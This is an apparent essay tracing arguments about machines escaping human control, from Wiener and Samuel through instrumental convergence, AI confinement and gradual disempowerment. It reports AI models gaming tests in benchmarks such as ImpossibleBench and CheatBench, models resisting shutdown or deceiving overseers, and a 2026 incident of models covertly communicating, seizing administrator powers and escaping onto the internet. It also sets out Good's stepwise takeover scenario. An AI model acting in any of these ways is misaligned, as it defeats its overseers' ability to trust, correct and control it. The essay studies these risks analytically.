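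Speed would matter less if machines always did what people really wanted. Wiener doubted that they would, and compared them to the magic in folk tales, which tends to grant exactly what people ask for. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", an elderly couple get a charm that grants three wishes. They wish for £200. Soon afterwards a man from the factory where their son works tells them that their son has been killed by the machinery, and that the company, without admitting responsibility, is giving them £200. They wish for their son back, and a ghost knocks at the door. They use the third wish to send it away.

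Wiener worried most about nuclear war. He thought it quite likely that people would use learning machines to decide when to launch a nuclear attack. Such a machine could not learn from real nuclear wars, because humanity would probably not survive enough of them. It would have to practise on a war game, and would learn to win by the rules of that game. If the rules did not match what people wanted for their country, the machine might sacrifice the country's survival to win on points. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a 1964 interview with U.S. News & World Report, he warned that the criterion for winning must be what you really want, "not a formalization of what you want". He thought people would do better to build systems that predict the consequences of an attack and tell them when not to launch one.

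The conclusion of the 1960 paper combines the problem of purposes with the problem of speed. It has two conditions:

1. The purpose that people put into the machine is not the one they really have.
2. They cannot intervene in time, because the machine acts too fast or irrevocably and they lack the information.

If both conditions hold, people should expect a bad result. Wiener advised that if we cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, we must first make certain that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one we really have.

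A badly stated purpose is much less serious if we can interfere with the machine, and being unable to interfere is much less serious if the purpose is right. People often begin with a badly stated purpose and correct it as they go along, and Wiener thought that this was how we usually get what we want. An airbag inflates too quickly for anyone to interfere, but its purpose is simple and its designers know it. The machine must also be powerful enough to do damage, which the paper assumes. Wiener addressed this in 1964, when he wrote that people had got away with a poor understanding of their own purposes because they lacked the technical means to carry them out.

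The argument is hard to dispute, but people would struggle to follow the advice. The couple in the story wouldn't have thought to specify that the £200 must not be compensation for their son's death, and they could never have finished listing everything they did not want. It is therefore more practical to work on the second condition, by keeping people able to intervene. Wiener suggested something like this for machine translation. Nobody could write down complete rules for a good translation, so he proposed that an expert human translator teach the machine by correcting its exercises.

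### The clever slave

Wiener also compared machines to slaves. He objected to slavery because it is cruel, but also because it is self-contradictory. A master wants his slave to be intelligent, so that the slave can help him, and also to be subservient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He thought that in ancient times a clever Greek philosopher must often have dominated the less intelligent Roman who owned him. He argued that as machines became more efficient and worked at "a higher and higher psychological level", the rule of machines that Butler had foreseen would come nearer.

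This argument is weaker than the one about purposes. A Greek slave had a reason to manipulate his master because he wanted a life of his own, but a machine might be extremely clever and have no such reason. Wiener did not explain why intelligence alone would make a machine less subservient.

A more modest version of the argument still holds. A slave is useful because the master does not have to think through each task himself. If the master checks every step, he saves little effort, and if he does not, the outcome depends on the slave's judgement. He would face the same choice with a perfectly loyal slave or a machine. A master who does not check every step relies on the slave to understand what he wants, which leads back to the first condition.

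### Samuel's refutation

In September 1960, *Science* published a refutation by Samuel, whose program was the best evidence for Wiener's thesis. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* includes his central claim that a machine "is not a genie" and "does not possess a will". Samuel argued that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in. Any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions derived from these", which it reaches by following the programmer's rules. Anyone who disagrees, he argued, must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

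The idea goes back to the remark by Ada Lovelace that Hartree had quoted. To guard against exaggerated ideas of the powers of Babbage's Analytical Engine, she wrote in her 1843 notes that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do only what people know how to order it to do.

Lovelace was describing one machine, which would not have changed its own instructions by playing games. By the 1950s people were saying the same of computers in general. Good recalled in 1962 that speakers at symposia often repeated the cliché that a computer does "only what it is programmed to do", unless it goes wrong. He thought the cliché had been useful for explaining early computers to newcomers, but had "begun to wear thin" now that computers could play checkers and prove simple theorems, sometimes with better proofs than their programmers would have thought of.

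Good's example was the theorem that a triangle with two equal sides also has two equal angles. Schoolchildren usually learn to prove it by drawing an extra line down the middle, which the computer's proof doesn't need. It takes the triangle AOB, in which OA equals OB, and compares it with itself read backwards, as BOA. The two match in two sides and the angle between them, so they are congruent, and the angles at A and B must be equal. The Greek mathematician Pappus had found this proof some sixteen centuries earlier. But a programmer who had never thought of it could hardly have put it into the machine, except in the sense of supplying the rules that led to it.

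The cliché confuses two claims. The first is that everything a machine does results from what people put into it, which is true, at least if that includes the data it learns from. The second is that people know in advance everything the machine will do. This does not follow from the first because, as Turing argued, people need not know what their orders will lead to. Anyone can learn the rules of chess in an afternoon, but nobody knows everything that follows from them. Samuel's choice between magic and mechanical people leaves out the possibility that a machine follows its orders and still does something nobody foresaw. Good wrote in a note to his essay that we tend to say a machine has made a judgement when its programmers do not fully understand the logic of its decision.

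### Where the two men disagreed

Much of Samuel's reply misses Wiener's main argument, because the danger Wiener described does not require a machine with a will, and the bottle factory has none. Its owner wants as many bottles as possible, and making another bottle that nobody will buy is a "subsidiary intention" that follows from the owner's intention by the owner's rules. Samuel said machines work this way and found it reassuring because the intentions all come from people, but Wiener worried about what else might follow from those intentions.

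Wiener had made much the same point as Samuel some years earlier. In 1981, Samuel wrote comments on some of Wiener's papers for Pesi Masani, a mathematician at the University of Pittsburgh. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) quoted a 1952 paper in which Wiener said that the dangers of the machine were "not those of an independent will" but came from its being "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". In another draft, Samuel (1981) called this conclusion "still valid".

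Wiener was still making a similar argument in 1964, when he told U.S. News & World Report that talk of thinking robots taking over the earth was science fiction unless people got the idea of leaving everything to the machine. If people let machines become smarter than they were, he said, it would be suicide, not murder.

But Wiener was partly to blame for the misunderstanding. One of the stories in his 1960 paper is about a fisherman who frees a genie from a jar and finds that it has vowed to kill him. This genie has a hostile will of its own, rather than a tendency to take wishes too literally. The clever slave has a will too. If Samuel took these as Wiener's picture of a machine, his reply that a machine is not a genie was reasonable.

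Wiener and Samuel disagreed more clearly about whether a machine can be original. Samuel wrote that it cannot be until someone has told it how to proceed. He had told his checkers program how to look for better weights, but not which weights were better. Whether that counts as telling it how to proceed seems largely a matter of definition. A machine can ruin the owner of a bottle factory whether or not it is original.

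Samuel and Wiener also disagreed about how much there was to fear. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that AI was "neither a myth nor a threat to man". By 1981 he thought Wiener had developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and that events had shown his fears to be "largely unjustified". He complained that people who took Wiener's view were "flaying the computer for man's failings". Wiener could have agreed that the failings were human and still held that a fast machine makes them more harmful.

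Samuel was right that computers had done a great deal of good by 1981 and that no disaster of the kind Wiener described had happened. But Wiener's claim was conditional, and few computers then had enough power and independence to meet its conditions. Samuel also thought Wiener had been calm in 1952 because he expected computers to remain far inferior to the brain. He then explained that they had since become enormously faster and more complex, which removes the reason for Wiener's calm. In a draft, Samuel admitted that Wiener would have been more worried if he had foreseen this.

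An unsigned note in Samuel's computer files, *Comments on 53i, 53j, and 54c* (1984), was kinder about Wiener's early articles on automatic factories. It suggested that some of his concerns had been unnecessary, "or perhaps it was his timely warnings that saved us". The note is not about the 1960 paper, but it raises a difficulty in judging any warning. If people heed it and avoid the danger, the warning can look unnecessary.

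### Goals met in letter only

Wiener had to illustrate his first condition with stories and imagined factories. Researchers now have many real examples, in which a system scores well by a method that defeats the point of the score. They call this reward hacking. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, describes some early cases. A program in a boat-racing game drove in circles collecting bonuses instead of finishing the race. A simulated claw hovered in front of a ball, which made a human judge think the claw had grabbed it. (Rogero's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, campaigns against building superintelligence, but other researchers had already documented these cases.) Both cases fit Wiener's account well, because the designers rewarded something close to what they wanted, and the programs earned the reward without doing the intended task.

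With language models, it is harder to tell whether a model has solved a problem or only satisfied the test. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoided this difficulty by giving models programming tasks that they could not honestly pass. They took existing tasks, each with a written description and a set of tests, and changed the tests to contradict the description. For instance, a function that should return 2 would pass only if it returned 3. They told the models to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any pass meant that the model had broken its instructions.

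OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible tasks in one set, which involved repairing large, real programs, and 2.9% in another, which consisted of short, self-contained problems. Some models edited the tests. Others counted how often the test called a function and changed the answer on the second call, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison came out true.

The researchers then tried several ways of reducing the cheating. The results for GPT-5, on tasks whose tests contradicted one another, were:

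| Change | Type of task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | Short problems | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | Repairs to large programs | 66% | 54% |
| An option to stop and call for a human | Repairs to large programs | 54% | 9% |

Stating the purpose more carefully almost eliminated the problem on short tasks, as Wiener would have hoped, but helped much less on complicated ones. On those, offering a way out worked better for GPT-5 but did much less for Claude Opus 4.1.

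One objection is that an impossible task looks broken, so a model that changes a bad test and says so may be trying to help. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection and avoids the problem by using tasks that look possible and make it clear that the user expects honest work. Each task also offers a way to cheat. In one, the agent is in a tournament and must use what a photograph shows to work out where it was taken. The image file contains a clue to another file with the correct coordinates. Noticing the clue does not count as cheating, but trying to read the coordinates file does.

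Phan and colleagues tested nine agents in ten kinds of work. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest overall cheating rate, at 11.2%, and Grok 4.7 had the highest, at 77.9%. The researchers planted opportunities to cheat, so these figures do not measure how often agents cheat in ordinary use. The rates depended heavily on the setting. When Muse Spark 1.3 ran in a general-purpose software framework instead of its maker's own, its average rate rose from 41.6% to 96.6%. In a chess task, cheating fell sharply after a change to one sentence of the instructions, which had asked the agent to beat the best chess algorithms and could be taken as an invitation to use one.

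Other evidence is more encouraging. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) tested eight models on twenty programming tasks and concluded that recent Claude models no longer had the problems users had reported in earlier ones. This is compatible with CheatBench, where Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated on software repairs but cheated in 62% of its attempts at mathematical research. Improvement in one kind of work may not carry over to another. Rogero found that studies disagree about whether more capable models cheat more, although the more capable ones do seem to cheat in more sophisticated ways.

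These results support Wiener's first condition but complicate his picture of magic that grants wishes literally. The monkey's paw did what the couple said rather than what they meant, but GPT-5 often worked around the tests even though the researchers had told it not to. In one of the CheatBench tasks, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein for an assessment of its own abilities. After seven rejected designs, it wrote that it should not look at a colleague's work, then opened the colleague's file in its next action. It had evidently represented the rule correctly, so explaining the rule more clearly would probably not have helped.

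The most likely reason is that people now put purposes into a machine in two ways. Developers first train the model by rewarding high scores, and users then give it instructions. If cheating raises the score, training strengthens the habit of cheating. In a study that Rogero describes, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models, gave OpenAI's o3 model conflicting information about what its users wanted and what its grader would reward. As training went on, the model increasingly chose what the grader would reward over what the users wanted.

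No programmer intended this purpose or wrote the rules that led to it, though Samuel could rightly say that it still came from people. His picture of derived intentions fits a program that a person wrote line by line much better than one whose behaviour comes mostly from training.

The benchmarks provide less evidence about Wiener's second condition, because the researchers could read the records afterwards and no one was harmed. Zhong and colleagues tested whether other language models could catch the cheating. These monitors detected 86–89% of it on the short problems, but only 42–65% on the repairs to large programs. People are therefore most likely to miss cheating in complicated work, where careful instructions are also least likely to prevent it.

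An incident at OpenAI in 2026 came closer to meeting both conditions. According to Rogero, models in training exploited an internal software system for more than two months, first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrator powers. OpenAI did not know until the system crashed in early July. It then withdrew those powers, fixed the flaws and continued the training. Within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system, and soon afterwards they broke out onto the internet and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on their tests. During the first two months OpenAI was in the position of Wiener's patient with ataxia, because it could have stopped the training at any time but did not know that anything was wrong. After the crash, it misjudged how much it had fixed.

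## How greater intelligence could become control

Butler and Turing both concluded that machines would come to rule, but neither stated the premise that the more intelligent kind ends up with the power. This could happen in two ways. Machines might take power, for which they would need a motive as well as the means. People might also give it to them, even if the machines had no motive to seek it.

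### People and rabbits

The most familiar support for the missing premise is a comparison between humans and other animals. People are weaker than gorillas, yet the survival of gorillas now depends on human decisions, and the obvious explanation is that people are more intelligent. Vinge used this comparison against Good, who had hoped for a docile machine. Vinge thought an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humankind's "tool" than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

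The comparison between humans and other animals shows that greater intelligence can lead to greater power, but not that it must. Humans took over the planet by pooling their knowledge over tens of thousands of years, and intelligence alone would not give one person in a forest control over the bears. Unlike rabbits, which had no part in designing humans, people design machines and have a chance to inspect them first and choose their goals.

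The biggest weakness in the argument that greater intelligence leads to control is that a machine may not want control. Humans descend from animals that competed for food, mates and territory, and the ones that did not care about winning left few descendants, but nobody has to build a machine to care about winning. Bostrom (2012) pointed out in *The Superintelligent Will* that even an intelligent alien would probably care about food, injury and offspring, because it too would have evolved, whereas an artificial mind need not care about any of these. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had a related doubt, quoted in the survey *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023). He thought people were confusing real advances in one aspect of AI with the far harder task of building "sentient volitional intelligence".

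Machines could still acquire some competitiveness. Firms keep the machines that win them business, as Butler saw, and language models learn from human writing, which contains much about ambition and revenge. These are reasons to look for such motives in a machine, but they don't justify assuming it has them.

### Goals that help with almost any other goal

Bostrom did not conclude that machines would be harmless. A machine with no desire for power might still seek it because power is useful. The idea appeared in fiction first. In Thomas J. Ryan's 1977 novel *The Adolescence of P1*, which is in Muehlhauser's timeline, a program that spreads from computer to computer comes to seek its own survival and more resources, and fakes its death so that it can grow in secret. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, turned the idea into a general argument, and Bostrom developed it. Set out as premises,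 it goes roughly like this:

1. A capable machine has a goal, and it chooses the actions that it expects to achieve the goal best.
2. Whatever the goal is, the machine will usually achieve more of it if it keeps running, keeps the same goal, becomes more capable and has more resources.
3. So it will usually have a reason to seek these things, even if nobody gave it a wish for them.
4. People can switch the machine off, change its goal and use up resources that it could have used.
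5. So it will often have a reason to stop them.

Goals such as survival and resources are instrumental, meaning that an agent seeks them because they help with many other aims. An agent can seek them without feeling anything, which is why Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word "drive". He remarked that nobody would say people have a drive to fill in their tax returns, although people with very different aims all do it.

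Omohundro's example was a robot that plays chess. If someone switches it off, it can play no more games, so being switched off is one of the worst outcomes by its own standard. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a ten-minute presentation of the argument, he predicted that unless people designed the robot very carefully, it would resist unplugging, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources. It would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he complained that his nine-year-old nephew followed the logic easily while very smart adults shouted at him about it. The logic is simple, but the adults could reasonably dispute whether real machines would fit the premises.

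Many programs do not act on a single consistent goal, but Omohundro argued that inconsistency wastes time and energy. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and never end up better off. A machine that could rewrite itself would find such faults and remove them. Bostrom was less sure that it would, because an agent that does not expect anyone to exploit its inconsistencies may lose little by keeping them.

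Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. The thesis answers the objection that a machine clever enough to outwit people would surely be wise enough to know better. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who did not believe that a superintelligent system "wouldn't care about our values". Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which works as well for counting grains of sand as for curing diseases. Even if there are moral facts that every fully rational being would obey, a machine could be superb at planning and still fail to recognise them.

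That seems right, but it is a claim that a sand-counting superintelligence is possible, not that one is likely. Bostrom also thought a machine with a simple goal like this would be easier to build than one with humanlike values. This is less obvious now that the leading systems start by learning from human writing.

### Objections to the argument

Intelligence does not bring with it any wish to dominate, as critics often say, and Omohundro and Bostrom never claimed that it did. An article in Scientific American gives the example of a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. The robot cannot fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so simply having a purpose gives it an incentive to disable its off switch.

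A better version of the objection is that the machine might not have goals about the world outside its task. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) makes this point about chess programs. A chess program's goal covers only the positions that can arise in a game. With more computing power the program searches more positions, but its search never includes the power cord, because the cord is not part of any chess position.

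Ordinary chess programs have become far better than any human without threatening anyone, because they can only choose chess moves. AI agents are much less limited. They operate computers, write and run their own programs, and can use files, passwords and other machines. Restricting agents enough to make them as safe as a chess program would therefore remove much of what makes them useful.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also wonders why a machine could not direct air traffic or write emails without wanting anything. But he grants for the sake of argument that the machine has desires, and disputes the inference that it will seek whatever would be useful for satisfying them. He points out that being a billionaire would help him with many of his aims, but he is not trying to become one because it would take too much time and might well fail. Similarly, a machine whose only goal is to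 bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and gather resources.

Whether a machine gains by resisting shutdown depends on the risk of trying. Suppose that a chess robot expects to win 1,000 more games if it keeps running, and that there is a 10% chance that its owners will switch it off before it wins any. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect 900 wins. If it tries to disable the switch, and its owners dismantle it whenever an attempt fails, it can expect 1,000 wins multiplied by its chance of success. The robot therefore does better to leave the switch alone if an attempt has an 80% chance of success, which is worth 800 wins, but to disable it if the chance is 99%, which is worth 990.

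Gallow is therefore right that usefulness alone doesn't settle the question. But the robot's goal is the same in both cases, and only its chance of success has changed. A machine that behaves well while it is weak may stop once it becomes strong. Bostrom, too, warned that if a machine cooperates because cooperation serves its goal, its behaviour would take "a sinister turn" as soon as it expected to do better without people.

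Gallow then asks what a machine would do if we knew nothing about its desires. He represents desires as a score for every complete way the world could turn out, and assumes that the scores are random and independent. In a one-off decision, the machine is then equally likely to prefer either of any two options. In more complicated choices, it is biased towards options that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, or give it more choices later. These biases can be small. In one example with three options, the chances of the machine choosing each are about 38%, 33% and 29%, instead of a third each. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement, and concludes that the argument at best weakly supports the claim that superintelligence leads to catastrophe by default.

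This is a strong reply to the claim that nearly every possible goal leads to a grab for power, but it is much less reassuring about the machines that people will actually build. A 50% chance that a very powerful machine would prefer to resist its owners would be alarming enough. More importantly, nobody picks goals at random. If every possible future had its own unrelated score, a future with a thousand chess wins might score well and one with a thousand and one might score badly, so resources wouldn't reliably help. But people give machines goals such as making money or winning wars, and time and resources do help with those.

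On the other hand, if people choose the goals, they can try to choose modest ones, like delivering the milk. Even modest goals need some care. Bostrom imagines a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check that there are 32, and keep checking indefinitely, as long as doing so doesn't set back any of its goals. A safe goal therefore needs some limit on effort as well as on results.

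Other philosophers dispute particular steps in the argument. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationally pursuing one's goals does not require keeping them, which conflicts with Bostrom's view and perhaps with Gallow's. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and doubts that the existing accounts are adequate. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest that machines might want some power without wanting it enough to wipe out humanity. States seek power but do not destroy all their competitors, perhaps because they care at least a little about the people who live there. This is a fair point about extinction, but it is less reassuring about control, since states have often ruled the neighbours they spared.

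Recent tests give the argument some support. Researchers have put language models in invented situations where a shutdown or replacement would stop them from finishing a task, and some models have interfered with the shutdown or deceived the people in charge. How often they do this depends heavily on the model and the wording of its instructions. It is also hard to tell whether a model is protecting its task or imitating stories about rebellious machines. In a real incident at OpenAI in 2026, models in training gained administrator powers. They could have done so because the extra access was useful, without any wish to dominate anyone.

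### Taking control

A machine with a motive would still need the means. Like Turing, many people think first of turning off the power. In his 1970 article, Good described how it could fail:

1. The machine recommends people to be its operators.
2. It recommends paying them well, and selects older men who would not worry about losing their jobs.
3. It replaces the operators with robots, so that nobody can switch it off.
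4. It turns its opponents into figures of fun by calling them "Ludditeniks".
5. If necessary, it later arranges for their imprisonment or execution.

The switch works throughout the story, but the machine changes who is standing next to it. People surrender control in the first two steps, which require no force and hardly any deceit. A personnel department might make the same recommendations, and anyone who objected would seem to be objecting to good pay. By the third step nobody is in a position to use the switch, and only then does the machine seize control and start treating people badly.

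The weak point of this scenario is that people let the machine advise them about its own operators. They could forbid this, just as a sensible company does not let its treasurer choose the auditor. But the rule might be hard to enforce if the machine also advised on budgets or pensions, which affect who takes the job and how long they stay. Good concluded that people must monitor the "motivation" of the machines, as they should with politicians.

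Another precaution is to confine the machine, so that it can affect the world only through the information it gives people. The engineer Eric Drexler had argued that physical confinement or built-in rules would let people examine a superhuman machine's results and use them safely. Vinge thought confinement was "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being confined to their house, with limited access to outside information, by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. Over a period of years, they would surely come up with some "helpful advice" that incidentally set them free.

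At that speed, the prisoner could do ten years of planning in about five minutes of the keepers' time. During an eight-hour shift, the prisoner would have more than nine hundred years to think.

The comparison is vivid partly because readers who imagine being locked in a house assume, without noticing, that the prisoner wants to get out. A machine would need some reason to leave, such as the ones Omohundro described. A prisoner who knew nothing about the keepers could also think for nine hundred years without finding out what would persuade them. This is little comfort with language models, which are trained on an enormous amount of writing about people before they are confined. Keepers who accept only answers they can check, such as mathematical proofs, leave less room for dangerous advice.

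But the more the keepers restrict the machine, the less useful it is to them. Vinge similarly thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, and that human competition would then favour the more dangerous kind. If he was right, competition might lead the keepers to free the machine before it had persuaded them to.

### Giving control away

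In 1966, Cade described the same trade-off for a whole country. He thought the country must either restrict its machine's information and get worse advice, or let the machine govern. He also thought a nation led by a "superior, unemotional intelligence" would quickly dominate the world, so somebody would build such a machine sooner or later. He expected the rivalry between nations to end in a single dictatorship over the Earth.

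One half of the dilemma holds only if ministers cannot judge the machine's advice or do not dare to reject it. Otherwise, a machine that knows everything the government knows does not govern the country, any more than a well-informed civil servant does. Rivalry could make ministers afraid to reject the advice. Suppose they reject ten of every hundred recommendations, and the machine was right about nine of those ten. They have corrected one mistake and made nine, so a rival that always obeys its machine pulls ahead. Ministers in that position would soon learn to accept every recommendation, including the mistaken one they would have rejected, which might start a war.

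If both countries fear this outcome, each has a reason to hold back as long as it can verify that the other is holding back too. Vinge argued that restraint was hopeless because, even if every government understood the danger, banning such machines would only ensure that someone else got them first.

In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), people give up control without pressure from any rival. They live alone in underground cells, where a worldwide Machine brings them food, air, music and conversation at the touch of a button. A Central Committee still announces changes, but it does not really cause them. Each engineer knows one part of the Machine, and nobody alive understands the whole. When the music starts to jar, people complain, learn that the Mending Apparatus will deal with it, and get used to the noise. Then the Mending Apparatus itself breaks down, the Machine stops,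 and the people who depend on it die.

Forster's Machine is not obviously intelligent and needs no motive. Butler had argued that people could not do without their machines. Forster's people have also forgotten how the Machine works, so they could not take back control even if they all wanted to. The story is not evidence that this will happen, and its least believable part is how few people object.

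In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) try to explain how a modern society could end up in a similar position. They give two reasons why economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do. One is that people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The other, which Kulveit and colleagues think may matter more, is that all three have always needed human work. For over a century, about 60% of American GDP has gone to pay for labour, which gives people money to spend and businesses a reason to supply what they want. Governments need taxpayers, as well as soldiers and police, who might refuse an order. Even a harmful ideology needs enough living followers to spread it.

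If AI does the work that governments and firms now rely on people to do, that reliance no longer gives them a reason to serve people. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies, with machines policing its streets, could ignore its citizens even more easily. This could happen without any machine seeking power, even if each did exactly what its user asked. Firms and governments hand decisions to AI because those that keep people in charge fall behind.

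Butler hoped that machines would treat people kindly because they depended on them, but Kulveit and colleagues fear what happens when nobody needs people.

They also think the obvious remedies may only replace one problem with another. If the government taxes AI and pays everyone an income, people depend on the government for their money just when it has less reason to listen to them. In the milder outcome, people are richer than ever but make fewer and fewer of the decisions. In the worse one, machines outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy.

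The argument is weaker if people own the machines. Shareholders do not need wages, and an owner whose AI invests for them need not fall behind. But many people own very little, and those who own more depend on the government staying secure enough to protect their property.

The online essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad. It argues that people are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that AI that really shared our aims could manage difficult problems better and even increase our effective control over events. Refusing to hand over decisions might then be a grave mistake. Many ordinary decisions do go better when we delegate them. A patient who leaves the details of an operation to a good surgeon gets more of what he wants. But he can choose another surgeon next time, whereas Kulveit and colleagues worry that people would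 lose the power to take their decisions back from AI.

The essay also addresses the objection that people could respond to problems as they emerge. Many people similarly expect AI systems in general to fail in small ways before they fail disastrously. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy liken waiting for this to buying a fire extinguisher once the house is in flames. The comparison is a little unfair, because small failures can teach people to take precautions. But people may not recognize the early stages of a gradual surrender as failures if incomes are rising, crime is falling and public services are improving.

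Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that the people in such accounts are too passive. He says Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes things worse, and show society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. But people react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. If customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if its finances were sound. The expectation of very powerful AI could likewise cause political upheaval before the AI exists.

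Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but they expect AI companies to use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and governments to use AI to predict and prevent protests. Jedlička is right that they give resistance little chance of success. His objection makes a smooth, unopposed loss of human control less plausible, but it does not show that the opposition would win. Conflict could even speed up that loss if frightened governments turned to machines to keep order or to get ahead of an enemy.

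### Three hard cases

In some of the situations described above, people can still give a machine orders or switch it off, but it is hard to say whether they control it.

Suppose a machine runs a country's electricity and hospitals. Its operators can switch it off at any time, but doing so would kill about a thousand people. They can therefore use the switch only to prevent damage worse than that, and they have no control over smaller faults unless they can correct the machine while it runs. If the machine also takes over the water supply, switching it off would do even more harm, and the operators lose some of their control even though nobody has changed the switch. A backup system that could keep the hospitals running would restore that control.

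Suppose that an official has to approve everything the machine recommends, and always does. Whether the official still has control depends on whether they would notice bad advice and reject it. Approval alone is not enough for control. British monarchs have approved every bill that Parliament has sent them since 1708, and nobody thinks that they control what becomes law. But a perfect record of approval does not prove that the official has lost control, because a careful official would also approve everything if the machine's advice were always good.

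An official who has accepted a thousand recommendations from an AI without refusing any may not be checking them. If one in a hundred were bad and the official caught half of the bad ones, there should be about five refusals, and the chance of seeing none would be less than 1%. So either the advice is better than that or the official is not really checking it. Mixing in some bad recommendations on purpose could show which is true. If the official can catch them only with the help of another AI, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, control depends partly on whether that AI is reliable.

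In the remaining case, a machine obeys an owner who cannot understand the options. Wiener doubted that a machine could be both highly intelligent and completely obedient, but Vinge imagined "a willing slave" with a thousand times its owner's abilities. It could satisfy every safe wish and still have 99.9% of its time free. People would live in a new universe that they "never really understood".

The owner can stop this machine whenever he likes, and it does whatever he chooses. But if it offers him two plans and he cannot tell how they differ, he is only guessing when he picks one. He doesn't need to understand everything about them. A patient choosing between two operations doesn't need to know how the surgeon performs them, as long as he knows that one will probably let him walk again and the other may blind him. The owner would have the same kind of control if somebody explained how the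 plans would affect what he cares about.

When a plan is far too complicated for a person to understand, the machine will usually be the one that explains it to him. Even a perfectly honest machine has to leave out nearly everything, and its selection of what to mention may determine what he chooses. He can still live with the results for a while and reverse the ones he dislikes, unless the plan is irreversible. In that case, he has no control over what his orders bring about, even though the machine obeys every one of them.

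## How researchers and governments received the warnings

By 1965, anyone who followed science could have come across the argument that machines might surpass people and escape their control, yet for decades hardly any institution did anything about it. Turing had made the argument on the radio and Wiener had made it in *Science*. Good's paper on the ultraintelligent machine grew out of talks he gave at a neuropsychiatric institute in Los Angeles in October 1962 and to electrical engineers in January 1963, according to his own note, reprinted in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*.

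### Machine intelligence on the defensive

The main dispute in those years was whether machines could be intelligent at all. Good recalled in 1962 that most scientists had denied this was possible when Turing first wrote on the subject, reasoning by a kind of "biological induction". Their argument was presumably that only living things had ever thought.

Paul Armer, who worked on computing at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, believed that hostile attitudes were holding research back. In his article *Attitudes toward Intelligent Machines*, he asked critics to tolerate the work even if they expected it to fail. He put people and machines on a single continuum of intelligence. In a passage that Hubert Dreyfus (1965) quoted in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, he argued that machines might have an upper limit, but that nobody had evidence that the machines of the day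 were close to it. Because he was asking sceptics to tolerate a new field, he had little reason to add that its products might one day take over.

In February 1964, U.S. News & World Report asked Robert Fano, who ran a large computing project at MIT, about halting computer technology before it was too late. Fano replied that halting it would be like trying to stop a river from reaching the sea, and that people should build dams to control the flow. He also compared the computer to a knife, which is dangerous only in the wrong hands.

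Wiener, interviewed in the same issue, blamed "intellectual laziness" and the worship of gadgets. He thought people used computers intelligently in about 10% of cases. When the interviewer asked whether machines might learn more than people, he answered "certainly not for a long time, if ever". He said people could never unlearn how to build computers but could decline to use them, just as a country need not use a new weapon as soon as it has one.

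If the danger is laziness, the remedy is for people to be less lazy, which leaves a government very little to do. Wiener's 1960 paper had described a harder problem that even careful people would face, because a machine can act faster than anyone can correct it.

In *Fortune* that October, Burck began with unemployment, which worried columnists most. He answered the fear of superior machines with the views of Samuel, who had published a refutation of Wiener in 1960. Samuel expected computers to design more powerful computers, but only after someone had shown them how. He thought people would remain superior because teaching a machine to be intelligent took more understanding than the machine itself would have. That premise has turned out to be wrong. Engineers now train systems whose inner workings they understand poorly, without first having a theory of intelligence.

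Burck also passed on an estimate that copying the brain's cells and connections would cost more than $1 quintillion, at five cents a cell and one cent a connection. The figures in his own article give a very different answer. Ten billion cells would cost $500 million, and a hundred connections for each cell would cost another $10 billion. That is about a hundred-millionth of the sum he printed, and less than half of what the United States spent on the Apollo programme. (Nobody knew how to wire the parts together, which was the real obstacle.)

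Burck gave more weight to the fear that people would hand over decisions they should make themselves. David Johnson, of the University of Washington, and Arthur Kobler, a psychologist, had just warned in *Science* that a computer's neat answers could tempt people to skip value judgements. For example, a program might choose a highway's route from physical measurements alone, without accounting for how ugly the result would be. They also worried that military systems would react before the people nominally in charge had time to decide.

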